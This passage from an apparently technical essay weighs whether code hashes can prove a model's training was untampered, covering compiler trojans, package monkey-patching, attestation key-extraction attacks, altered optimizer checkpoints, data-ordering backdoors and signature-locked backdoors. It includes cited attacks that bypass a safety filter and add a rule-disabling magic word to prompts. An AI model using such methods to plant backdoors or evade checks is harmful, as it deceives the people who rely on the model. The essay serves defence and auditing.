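2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this. The attacker therefore adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source. When it compiles that source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once, to produce a malicious compiler.
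4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source and installs the malicious compiler as the official one.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But compiling the clean compiler source with the installed compiler produces another malicious compiler, which again adds the secret password to the login program.

The same method would work on an optimizer. A malicious compiler could recognise the source of fused Adam and add a hidden term to the compiled version. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the source, and the compiled file would match its published hash. No such attack on an optimizer is publicly known.

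### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler worked out a way to detect Thompson's attack using a second compiler, and published it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its published source code and $T$ a different compiler, preferably from another developer. $T(s)$ means the program that $T$ produces from $s$. The check has two compilations and a comparison:

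$$B = T(s) \qquad C = B(s) \qquad C \overset{?}{=} A$$

$A$ is supposed to be the result of compiling $s$ with $A$ itself, so if it is honest, $A(s) = A$. $B$ was compiled from the same source by another compiler, so its instructions differ from those of $A$, but the two should give the same output for the same input. $C$ should therefore be identical to $A$, bit for bit. If $A$ contains Thompson's hidden code, $C$ will lack it and the two will differ.

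The method assumes that $T$ does not contain the same attack, although $T$ may have unrelated faults. The compiler must always give the same output for the same input. The computer that runs the check and the program that compares the files must not have been tampered with. Even then, a match shows only that $A$ corresponds to $s$, so somebody still has to read $s$. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, in a 2009 dissertation.

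Outsiders cannot apply the method to NVIDIA's compiler for graphics-processor code, because NVIDIA does not publish the source $s$ that the method starts from. Clang, an open-source compiler, can do most of the translation, but it still uses NVIDIA's own program for the last step.

### What reproducible builds add

A reproducible build gives bit-identical output whenever someone builds the same source in the same specified environment. Several organizations can therefore build a package separately and compare hashes. If an attacker has tampered with the project's build server, the official package will not match the others. A rebuild from LiteLLM's public source would have exposed the October release if its untampered releases could be reproduced exactly.

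The rebuilders must start from the source that people reviewed. If two organizations had rebuilt XZ from its release archive, both could have produced the same backdoored library, and their matching hashes would have been false reassurance. The compiler matters too, because the specified build environment normally includes a particular one. If that compiler contains Thompson's attack, every rebuild will reproduce the hidden code. Diverse double-compiling can check the compiler, and a reproducible build can then check the programs it compiles.

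The rebuilders also need a detailed record of the compiler's settings, because the setting that accounted for most of the mismatches in Liu and Tsai's quantization study can also change a compiled optimizer.

### Whether reviewers would notice a tampered optimizer

The Python code for plain Adam is short enough to review, but it calls compiled functions to do the arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A complete review must also cover those functions, the fused version of Adam if training uses it, and the scripts that build them all.

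Malicious code is easier to spot if it needs a lot of data. Suppose a backdoor requires changes to 1,000 chosen weights. With four bytes to store each weight's position and two for the size of the change, the list takes up 6 kilobytes. Those thousands of unexplained characters would look suspicious in a Python file, but the same data would be very hard to find in gigabytes of compiled libraries. The loan example needs only one position and one number, which an attacker could disguise as an ordinary setting even in readable code.

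An attacker also has plausible excuses for adding malicious steps to numerical code. Real optimizers contain small constants that prevent division by zero, limits on the size of gradients and special cases for different hardware. A reviewer may accept one more correction term if the attacker writes in a comment that it improves stability.

Even in public, widely used code, unintentional discrepancies can go unnoticed for years. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed out in 2017 that common libraries applied weight decay in Adam by adding it to the gradient. This is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly in plain SGD, once the settings are adjusted for the learning rate, but not in Adam, which rescales the gradient.

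The Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write code that looks innocent but misbehaves, shows what a skilled programmer can hide. The 2015 task was to write a function for nuclear inspectors that compares a warhead's radiation measurements with a reference. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, the same type name meant 64-bit numbers in one file and 32-bit numbers in another, so the program misread its data and could accept a fake warhead. Each file looked normal on its own.

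AI models can now help review code. Willison (2026) describes how a developer used Anthropic's Claude in March to inspect the malicious LiteLLM package, and how Claude confirmed the attack and suggested whom to tell at PyPI. But this was an easy case, because the package contained a 34-kilobyte file whose only purpose was to run a block of encoded text.

A harder test appears in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers compiled an older version of XZ and the backdoored one, then asked two OpenAI models to summarise the differences between the compiled libraries and judge whether they were malicious. The results depended on which model wrote the summary and which one judged it:

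| Summary by | Judged by GPT-5 | Judged by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | Malicious | Benign |

This is encouraging, because the models worked from compiled code that few people could read. However, the result covers only one backdoor, and the attack had been famous for more than a year, so the models may have learned about it in training. A hidden term in an optimizer may also be harder to spot, because changing weights is the optimizer's job, whereas a compression library has no reason to interfere with logins as the XZ backdoor did. Newer models would probably do better, but no published study appears to have tested human or AI reviewers on a tampered optimizer.

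### What would settle the question for one team

A team can gather its own evidence about the version it plans to use without waiting for such a study, starting with a review by people who have no role in the project. LiteLLM's rule requiring two engineers for a release failed because the attacker held both engineers' tokens. An outside reviewer with separate accounts would have been harder to impersonate. The reviewers should record which version of the source they read, including the build scripts.

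At least two organizations should then build the package from that source and compare the results with the official release. Someone has to explain every difference before the team accepts the package. Using different compilers would guard against a malicious compiler, but the compiled files would no longer match bit for bit, so the team would have to compare how they behave.

The optimizer is well suited to that kind of comparison. The team runs one step of the packaged Adam and one step of an independently written Adam, using the same weights, gradients, settings and saved state, and compares every resulting weight. The two sets of weights should agree except for rounding.

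This test should use 32-bit numbers, which make it very sensitive. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a weight of 0.02 by 0.01 over 1,000 steps. The hidden term then adds 0.00001 per step. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000000002 apart, so the hidden term is more than 5,000 times larger than that gap. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the gap is about 0.00012, and the same term could disappear in rounding.

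Testing can miss code that misbehaves only under certain conditions. A tampered optimizer might act only near the end of training, or only on one public model. The team can cover many such cases by testing with its real starting weights and planned learning rates. Adam keeps the step number in its saved state, so testers can set it to 99,999 and check a late step without running the earlier ones. They cannot try every condition, so they also need to review the source code. Recomputing the updates recorded during the real run would remove most of the guesswork about which conditions to test.

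A team that still distrusts the packaged optimizer can write its own. Plain Adam takes about a page of Python, and two colleagues can check it against the published formula. It runs more slowly than the fused version and still depends on PyTorch's compiled arithmetic, but general operations such as addition and division are easier to test against another library than a complete fused optimizer is.

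## Whether the code that was hashed is the code that runs

Suppose reviewers have read Adam's source code, found nothing wrong and recorded its hash, and the file on the training machine matches. The graphics processor still doesn't run that file directly. It runs machine instructions that depend on Python, PyTorch, compilers and a driver, and other packages in the same program can also interfere. An attacker who controls any of this software can change the weight updates without changing the source file.

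### From the source file to the graphics processor

PyTorch keeps Adam's Python code in a single source file. The first time a program imports it, Python translates it into bytecode, which the Python interpreter can execute, and saves the bytecode in a cache folder. Later programs load the cached bytecode instead. By default, Python checks only that the source file still has the size and modification time recorded in the cache. An attacker who can write to the cache could therefore make Python run a different optimizer while the source file keeps the right hash. Packages' hash lists usually omit cached files because each machine generates them. Clearing the cache before a job forces Python to translate the reviewed file again.

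Importing the file creates the `Adam` class, including its `step()` function, in memory. Python lets any code in the same program replace that function with another. If that happens, the file still contains the reviewed function, but the program no longer calls it.

Hooks can interfere even if the program calls the right function. Besides the hooks that run before and after each step, PyTorch has hooks that run as soon as the program computes a gradient. Logging and debugging tools use them legitimately, but a malicious hook could change the gradients before Adam uses them, even if Adam then follows its formula exactly.

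PyTorch's compiled libraries do Adam's arithmetic by launching kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processor. In the fused version, the Python code mainly collects the weights and gradients and passes them to one kernel, so the hashed file does not contain the formula. If the team uses PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, the training machine generates new kernels and stores them in another cache. PyTorch's developers cannot publish hashes for these kernels in advance, because they depend on the user's model and hardware.

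Finally, NVIDIA's driver loads the kernels onto the graphics processor. If a library has no machine code for that type of processor, the driver compiles it from an intermediate form and caches the result.

| Stage | What a matching hash of the source file still guarantees |
|---|---|
| Source file | The text is the text that reviewers read |
| Cached bytecode | Nothing, unless Python made the bytecode from that file |
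| Imported object | Python loaded the reviewed function, if the bytecode is genuine, but the program may call another |
| Hooks | The reviewed function follows the formula, but a hook may change its inputs or its results |
| Compiled or fused kernel | The Python code asks for the right kernel, but the kernel may compute something else |
| Graphics libraries and driver | Nothing |

### How one package can replace another's functions

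Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) showed in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* how easily one Python package can interfere with another. All packages in a Python program share the same memory, and Python does not isolate them from one another.

In their simplest example, which is harmless, a compromised package imports PyTorch and sets `torch.pi`, PyTorch's value for π, to 3.0. Any program that imports the compromised package then gets 3.0 whenever it uses `torch.pi`, whichever package it imported first. PyTorch's files on disk have not changed, so their hashes still match. The same kind of assignment can replace functions, including Adam's `step()`.

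In a second technique, a function can look back through the chain of calls that led to it and change the variables of the code that called it, even variables it was never passed. A tampered optimizer could use this to get around its main limitation, the lack of training examples. In a typical training loop, the current batch and its labels are variables of the code that calls `step()`. A replacement for `step()` could read them and teach the network a trigger, much as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious loss code did.

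Gao and colleagues did not attack an optimizer. They sketched attacks on other parts of a machine-learning program:

| What the package replaces | Effect |
|---|---|
| An image model's prediction function | Returns a chosen answer when a few pixels have secret values |
| A language model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Adds a sentence to the prompt that lets users switch off the model's rules with a magic word |
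| The method for shrinking images | Substitutes a weaker method, which allows a known attack with specially made images |
| The prediction function of an image generator | Hides the model's weights in its pictures, up to 24 kilobytes in one of 256 by 256 pixels |
| The code that sends prompts to a safety filter | Sends the filter a harmless prompt instead of the real one |
| The function that turns scores into probabilities | Hides suspicious queries from a detector of model theft |

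These attacks are proofs of concept. The paper gives no success rates for them, on real systems or otherwise, and does not show whether a reviewer would notice them. The printed code for the first attack lists five pixel positions but only four values, so it would not work as written, but the underlying mechanism is ordinary Python behaviour and is not in doubt.

The first two attacks also leave the model's weights clean, so the backdoor disappears if someone runs the model without the compromised package. A package that replaced the optimizer would put its backdoor in the weights, where it would remain after the package was removed.

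Machine-learning programs often have many dependencies through which such a package could enter. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and 14 for requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. Not every program imports all 305, but one compromised package among those it does import would be enough.

### Time of check and time of use

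A hash describes a file as it was when someone read it. If the program uses the file later, an attacker can change it in between. Security researchers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

For an optimizer, the first part of the gap is between hashing the file and importing it, which may last seconds or minutes. A program can close this part by reading the file into memory once, hashing those bytes and running the same bytes. The rest of the gap lasts from the import to the final training step, which may be weeks later. During that time, an attacker would change the function in memory, so hashing the file again every hour would not detect the change.

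Hashing the function in memory is difficult too. Gao and colleagues point out that a compromised package could overwrite both the function that performs the check and the reference value. The package may also run before the check does. The malicious LiteLLM code of 2026 ran whenever Python started, so it would have been active before any checking script written in Python. Gao and colleagues mention inspecting the program's memory from a separate process, but they consider this "overly complicated".

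The weights and the training data have the same problem. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that programs usually hash a model on the CPU and then copy it to the GPU, so someone could change it in between. Like Gan and Ghodsi, they hash it on the GPU instead. Hardware can't yet prove that nobody interfered with this hashing. That proof depends on TDX Connect, an Intel feature that extends protected memory to GPUs.

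*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) closes the gap for training data too large to fit in protected memory. The system hashes each record when the training program reads it and, like Sentry, combines the hashes so that the result is the same whatever order the records are read in. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so an attacker cannot swap two records unnoticed.

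### How long the list of hashes becomes

The list has to include all the software in the program to cover every package that might replace `step()`. In the AI system that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, the 48 projects account for only 82.6 million of the 392 million lines of code. They declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the full set of 11,508 packages adds the other 309 million lines, so a team that chooses these projects also gets nearly four times as much code that it did not choose.

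The count excludes graphics drivers, which programs load only at run time, and the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

At 40 bytes a line, 392 million lines of code take up about 16 gigabytes, which a computer could hash in under 15 seconds even at the slowest speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for a published model. But a reviewer who read 2,000 lines every working day would need more than 800 years to finish. A team can therefore establish that none of the files have changed since it made the list, but it has to trust most of the code without reading it.

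Rahaman and colleagues argue that even a complete list would not be enough, because signing and reproducible builds authenticate the package that someone installed, "not what it does to tensors once it runs". (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a layer's weights or gradients.) A signed and reproducibly built extension could still change gradients through ordinary, permitted operations.

The objection is strongest when a team has approved the extension, perhaps because it speeds up training. Rahaman and colleagues also explain why comparing the running computation with a trusted copy is harder than comparing files. Software such as ONNX Runtime merges and rearranges a model's operations before running them, and the resulting computation depends on the software versions, settings and hardware. Nobody publishes reference versions of these rearranged computations, so there is no trusted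 hash to compare with.

### Measuring the whole machine

Supporters of hashing answer much of this by proposing to measure everything on the machine and use the hardware to certify the result. This approach combines several existing techniques.

**Hashing the whole image.** One hash can identify a whole container image, including Python, PyTorch and any cached bytecode, so the team does not have to list the packages one by one. This is useful because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, an image may combine several older images whose full contents no single document lists. But a running container normally has a writable layer on top of the image, and changes there do not alter the image's hash. Checking that hash could therefore have missed the edits that the ByteDance intern allegedly made inside containers. The graphics driver usually comes from the host machine, so the image's hash does not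 cover it either.

**Read-only file systems.** Making the files read-only stops ordinary programs from changing them. A Linux feature called dm-verity also protects against someone who alters the disk directly. It keeps a tree of hashes of the disk's blocks, and the operating system checks each block whenever it reads it from the disk. This closes the gap between checking a file and using it. The training program still needs a writable place for newly compiled kernels, unless the team compiles them in advance and includes them in the image.

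**Measured boot.** A check by the operating system is worthless if an attacker has replaced the operating system. In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, beginning with the machine's firmware. A security chip stores the results in a register that software can extend but not set freely. If the register holds $r$ and the next measurement is $m$, the new value is

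$$r' = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. Malicious software that loads late can add further measurements, but it cannot remove the record of its own loading without restarting the machine.

In remote attestation, someone elsewhere sends the machine a random number. The hardware signs that number and these measurements with a key that software should not be able to read, then sends back the signed report. Including the number prevents the machine's owner from reusing an old report. The person who sent it then checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values.

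**Confidential computing.** Even if the report is accurate, a cloud provider could change the program's memory afterwards, because it controls the host machine. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a virtual machine whose memory the host cannot read or alter. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the graphics processor and encrypts data sent to and from it.

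Chantasantitam and colleagues combine these pieces for training, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The hardware measures the virtual machine's image before the machine starts. The graphics processor supplies its own signed report on its driver, firmware and configuration. During the job, software inside the virtual machine hashes the training data, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights, and adds these hashes to the Intel processor's report. If a provider loaded an image with a tampered optimizer, its measurement would be different, and the customer could detect the change.

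| Technique | What it measures | When | Does it detect later changes in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image hash | Every file in the container image | Before launch | No |
| dm-verity | Each block of the disk | At every read from the disk | No |
| Measured boot | Firmware, operating system and any later software the team includes | As each part loads | No |
| Remote attestation | Nothing new, but it signs the other measurements | On request | No |
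| Confidential computing | The virtual machine's image and the graphics processor's setup | At launch | No, but it blocks changes by the host |

The last column shows the main weakness of this reply. Confidential computing protects the virtual machine from the host, but it does not protect packages inside the virtual machine from each other. If the approved image contains a package that replaces `step()` after launch, the attestation report will be correct, but the training will still go wrong.

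The package is at least part of the measured image, so investigators could find it later. Code that arrives after launch, such as custom code that comes with a model, is harder to trace. Gao and colleagues note that developers often let Hugging Face's library run this custom code by default. Some older file formats for saved models can also run code when a program opens them. The image's hash covers neither kind of code, so the team has to block it or measure it separately.

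### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They ran each job with the protection on and off, using the same machine and the same disks:

| Training job | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Slowdown |
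|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. The slowdown comes entirely from encrypting traffic between the graphics processors. Running a finished model needs less of this traffic and slows down by only 1% to 3% with good settings, although it can slow down by 30% to 40% with standard software.

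These figures do not include attestation or the time to start the virtual machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that producing the attestation reports took about a second. Hashing the training data added almost no time when the data fitted in protected memory. When the program had to read it from disk, a training run for GPT-2 took 425 minutes instead of 401. Fine-tuning three larger models took at most 2.3% longer. The baseline machine in all these comparisons already had confidential computing switched on, so these overheads add to those in the table.

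Neither study covers a run on thousands of processors. Asad and Grunseid used one server and explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the fastest method of sending data between graphics processors in different servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of distributed training to future work. Cesarano and Monperrus call hardware-based attestation promising but say it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

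The protection also disables the standard tools for recording which kernels run on the graphics processor, because the tools' output could leak protected data. A team that relies on such records to catch a tampered optimizer would have to collect them in a separate, unprotected run.

### Attacks on attestation in 2025 and 2026

Remote attestation works only if the signing keys stay secret. Someone who extracts a key can sign a report listing the reference hash of an honest image and then run any optimizer they like. Researchers have extracted such keys several times.

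In September 2025, a team disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took less than $1,000 of hardware and less than 45 minutes, and gave the attackers a key that produced reports Intel's own software accepted. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap and a similar attack, Battering RAM, worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory.

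TEE.fail, disclosed that October, works on newer machines with DDR5 memory. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. SC Media explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted, and the researchers used these patterns to work out keys. They extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases from fully updated machines. They also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection, so that AI programs could run unprotected and still pass attestation.

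SecurityWeek points out that the attack requires physical access, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must control the machine's operating system. The attack then takes about three minutes. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret of AMD's attestation system using software alone, on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD made its signing keys depend on the firmware version so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware could not pass as an updated one. Someone with the root secret can derive the key for any version, and so can make an outdated machine pass as updated.

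How much these attacks weaken the case for attestation depends on who might tamper with the optimizer. An outsider who slips a malicious package into PyPI cannot attach a device to the victim's memory chips, so they cannot use TEE.fail. A hired training provider owns the machines and controls their operating systems, which is the access TEE.fail requires. Attestation is therefore least reliable against training providers, the attackers customers most need it to guard against. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

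The WireTap paper recommends that networks of protected machines not accept hardware from just anyone solely because it passes attestation. A customer who buys training can apply the same advice by choosing a provider that guards its data centres and has something to lose if caught tampering, and by avoiding processors known to be vulnerable to software attacks. Attestation then adds protection against remote intruders in the provider's systems and against employees who cannot physically reach the machines.

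### Keeping other code away from the optimizer

The remaining danger is approved code that misbehaves after launch. Gao and colleagues recommend examining every dependency for code that overwrites another package's functions or its caller's variables. Packages rarely need to do this, so a search should find few enough cases for security engineers to judge. Attackers can disguise such code, though, and then the team would have to watch the package while it runs.

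They also encourage developers of security-critical software to move from Python to compiled languages. This would rule out the easiest tricks but would not by itself separate the packages, because compiled code in the same process can still write to most of the process's memory. The extension that Rahaman and colleagues built for ONNX Runtime was itself compiled C++.

Running the optimizer in a separate process gives stronger protection, because the operating system normally prevents one process from changing another's memory. The training process would send gradients to the optimizer and receive new weights in return. A malicious package in the training process could no longer replace `step()`. The optimizer would also have to keep the master copy of the weights in its private memory. If the two processes shared that memory to save time, the package could change the weights directly.

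Copying slows training. For a model with seven billion weights, the 16-bit gradients take up 14 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second for encrypted transfers between the ordinary processor and one graphics processor. If the optimizer ran on the ordinary processor, sending the gradients over that link and the new weights back would add almost three seconds to every step. Keeping both processes on the graphics processor would be much faster, but the team would then rely on the driver to keep them apart.

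Even perfect separation protects only the update rule. An attacker in the training process could still send the optimizer false gradients, as Rahaman and colleagues' extension does, and the optimizer would apply them with the correct update rule.

Rahaman and colleagues suggest limiting what each extension may do. A team would switch off extension interfaces it does not use. A trusted layer would then let each remaining extension read or change only the data its job requires, and would log every change it makes to the computation. An extension that merges operations for speed, for example, might not be allowed to write to gradients. Nobody appears to have built such a layer for a major training library. Rahaman and colleagues expect it to be difficult, because honest extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones, and because extensions get some of their speed from working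 on the original data rather than a copy.

Without such limits, their malicious extension was hard to notice. None of the five malware scanners they tried identified it as malicious, mostly because the scanners' rules did not cover this kind of attack. A detector based on timing and summary statistics for each layer scored 0.492, where guessing would score 0.5.

Developers have given isolation little attention. Gao and colleagues used language models to search 549,635 discussions from 50 popular machine-learning projects for mentions of security measures. Version pinning came up at least ten times in 21 of the projects, but code isolation came up that often in only six. The discussions of pinning were mostly about keeping software working, not about attacks.

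A precaution that takes less work is to repeat the one-step test of Adam inside the real training program, after it has imported all its packages and registered its hooks, and to check the result on a separate machine. This tests the function that `step()` now refers to, along with any hooks and kernels the test triggers. It would catch a crude replacement of `step()` that a hash of the source file would miss. More sophisticated malicious code could detect the test, so the team would still need to recompute some updates from the actual run.

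## Whether an unmodified optimizer can be made to plant a backdoor

Suppose that the optimizer's code is honest, and that the reviewed code runs at every training step. An attacker may still be able to plant a backdoor by choosing the numbers the code works on. Each step computes

$$(\theta_t,\, s_t) = U(\theta_{t-1},\, s_{t-1},\, g_t;\, c)$$

where $U$ is the update rule, $\theta$ the weights, $s$ the optimizer state, $g_t$ the gradient and $c$ the settings. The gradient depends in turn on which samples are in the batch and, in many networks, on random choices during the step. A hash of the optimizer's code identifies $U$ and nothing else in the formula.

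### A starting weight that honest training leaves alone

In another invented example, the attacker leaves the optimizer alone and sets $w_3$ to 10 before training the loan classifier, whose third input is zero in all the training and test data. The gradient of $w_3$ is therefore always zero, so unmodified SGD without weight decay leaves the weight at 10. The result is the same backdoor that a tampered optimizer needed 1,000 steps to build.

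Anyone who looked at the starting weights would notice the 10, because PyTorch by default draws each weight in a layer with three inputs from between about −0.58 and 0.58. The attacker could avoid suspicion by choosing 0.5 and entering 20 in the third field instead of 1. Random starting weights that nobody had tampered with would also leave some weight on the unused field, and anyone who learned the sign of that weight could exploit it. Removing inputs that never vary is therefore safer than looking for odd weights.

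In larger networks, a check on the overall distribution of the initial weights can also miss tampering. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues that only rearranges these weights, so a histogram of them looks normal. The attack doesn't plant a backdoor, but it makes many neurons stop responding, and the network learns badly.

Fine-tuning gives an attacker a better opportunity, because the starting weights come from a model that somebody else trained. If that model already has a backdoor, honest fine-tuning may not remove it. The backdoors that Hong and colleagues wrote by hand mostly survived fine-tuning.

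### Altered averages in a saved checkpoint

Long training runs stop and resume, and the optimizer's state is stored in a file in between. As a second invented example, suppose that unmodified Adam has run for tens of thousands of steps on the same loan data, and that $w_3$ and both of Adam's running averages for it are 0. While the run is paused, an attacker changes the averages to $m = -1$ and $v = 0.000001$ and leaves every weight unchanged.

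The run resumes with a learning rate of 0.001, the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, and no weight decay. The gradient of $w_3$ is still zero, so both averages shrink at each step. At the $k$-th step after the pause, Adam raises the weight by

$$0.001 \times \frac{0.9^k}{\sqrt{0.000001 \times 0.999^k}} = \left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.999}}\right)^k \approx 0.9005^k$$

| Steps after the pause | Value of $w_3$ |
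|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5.88 |
| 20 | 7.93 |
| 50 | 9.00 |

The total approaches 9.05. Adam's code is unmodified and follows the published formula throughout. If the attacker had edited $w_3$ directly, anyone who compared the weights before and after the pause would have seen the edit. Here the weights match, and the change appears only after training resumes.

A simple test would expose these particular numbers. With the usual decay rates, no sequence of gradients can make $|m|/\sqrt{v}$ larger than about 7.3, but in the altered file it is 1,000. (The ratio reaches 7.3 if the gradient grows by about 11% at every step. Kingma and Ba's lower figure of 3.2 is for a single gradient after a long run of zeros.) An attacker who stayed within the limit could move a dormant weight by at most 0.066 before the effect died away. That is far less than 9, but small changes to many weights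 can be enough for a backdoor.

SGD with momentum is easier to abuse because it keeps no second average to compare with the first. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum factor of 0.9, changing the momentum buffer to −11 would raise a dormant weight by 9.9.

The optimizer's settings can then protect what the attacker has planted. Weight decay would slowly shrink a dormant weight, but the settings file can exempt that weight from decay. Many teams exempt some weights for ordinary reasons, so one more exemption would not look strange.

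### Choosing genuine samples that imitate poisoned ones

SGD uses only the average gradient of a batch, and quite different batches can have similar averages. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this to plant backdoors with unaltered images and correct labels. Their attacker controls only which samples the program receives next:

1. The attacker privately prepares a poisoned batch $\hat X$, with a trigger on the images and false labels, and computes its gradient.
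2. They draw 300 random batches of genuine samples and compute the gradient of each.
3. They give the training program the batch $X$ whose gradient is closest, which means the one with the smallest value of

$$\left\| \nabla_\theta L(\hat X, \theta) - \nabla_\theta L(X, \theta) \right\|^2$$

The poisoned batch never enters training, but the unmodified optimizer updates the weights roughly as if it had. An attacker who cannot see the model trains a substitute model on the same batches and uses its gradients instead.

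The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and measured the attack success rate, which they call trigger accuracy:

| Training data | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Altered images and labels | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Chosen genuine images, flag-like trigger, model known | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| The same, model unknown | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
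| Chosen genuine images, white-line trigger, model known | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| The same, model unknown | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

The paper's summary gives the best results, 91% ± 13 with the model known and 68% ± 19 with it unknown, compared with 99% for altered data. The ± figures are standard deviations across target classes, so the attack worked much better for some classes than for others. The flag-like trigger also covers the whole image. The white-line trigger, which covers only the top, did little better than chance when the model was unknown. Clean accuracy barely changed.

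"Data ordering" is a misleading name for the backdoor attack, because the attacker may repeat some samples and leave others out. The effect of one epoch of $N$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ shows why this matters:

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

The order of the samples affects only the second sum, which is usually much smaller because of the factor $\eta^2$. An attacker who can repeat and omit samples can also change the first sum. Requiring every sample to appear exactly once per epoch would therefore remove much of the attacker's power to plant a chosen behaviour.

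It would not prevent sabotage. When Shumailov and colleagues regrouped the CIFAR-10 samples into different batches without repeating any, test accuracy fell from 90.5% to about 30% at best.

Later work has strengthened the method mainly by giving the attacker more options. One of the attacks in *Augmentation Backdoors* uses AugMix, which blends randomly altered versions of an image. AugMix has many continuous random parameters, so the attacker can adjust them by gradient descent instead of searching through random batches. Trigger accuracy reached 95.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. The attack also needs modified augmentation code, which a hash of the whole training program would reveal.

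Changing only the order of the training data had a small effect in a 2026 test. Li, Qiu and colleagues moved 100 carefully chosen images to the front of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%, with one run per condition. Adding 200 specially made images cut accuracy to between 86% and 88% in most cases, even though the program shuffled the data. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor by changing only the order of the data.

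### How much an attacker can do with a seed

Programs shuffle data with a random number generator, which produces its whole sequence from a starting number called a seed. In a comment on the 2023 statistics blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, a reader imagines a code change that sets the seed to a fixed number, supposedly to make training more reproducible. Reviewers would probably approve the change, but its author might have chosen a seed that puts the data in a harmful order.

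A rough calculation suggests searching for a seed would be a weak way to plant a backdoor. In the 2021 attack, the attacker picked the best of 300 batches each time, and most models needed only three to five such batches. A seed fixes every batch in advance, and a random batch has about a 1 in 300 chance of being as good as the attacker's pick. Finding a seed that gives three good batches in a row would take about $300^3$, or 27 million, attempts. Ten in a row would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$.

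An attacker could get three good batches at the very start of fine-tuning a public model, because those gradients can be computed in advance. But thousands of ordinary batches would follow and might undo their effect. To put the good batches at the end, the attacker would have to simulate almost the whole run for every seed.

An attacker who controls each random choice separately can do much more. Dropout, a common technique, switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. In *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023), the attacker chooses which neurons to switch off but keeps to the correct proportion. On CIFAR-100, the precision for one class fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, so more than half of the images the model put in that class did not belong there. Overall accuracy did not fall. The sabotage had no trigger, and the attacker needed to see the labels.

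Yuan and colleagues point out that such an attack is easy to deny, since an honest generator could have made the same choices by chance. Recording every dropped neuron would also take a lot of computing resources. If the program derives its choices from a trusted seed, an auditor can recompute them without such a record.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began the study of backdoors that are provably hard to detect. In the paper, a dishonest trainer, like the startup that trains a bank's loan model, keeps a secret key and can use it to flip any of the model's answers by slightly changing the input. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by sending inputs to the model and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can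 find it even with all the weights and the training data.

Their first construction works for any model. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a signed message. If $w$ is most of the input, $y$ is a single bit and $\sigma$ is the part that may hold a signature, the altered model $\tilde h$ computes

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

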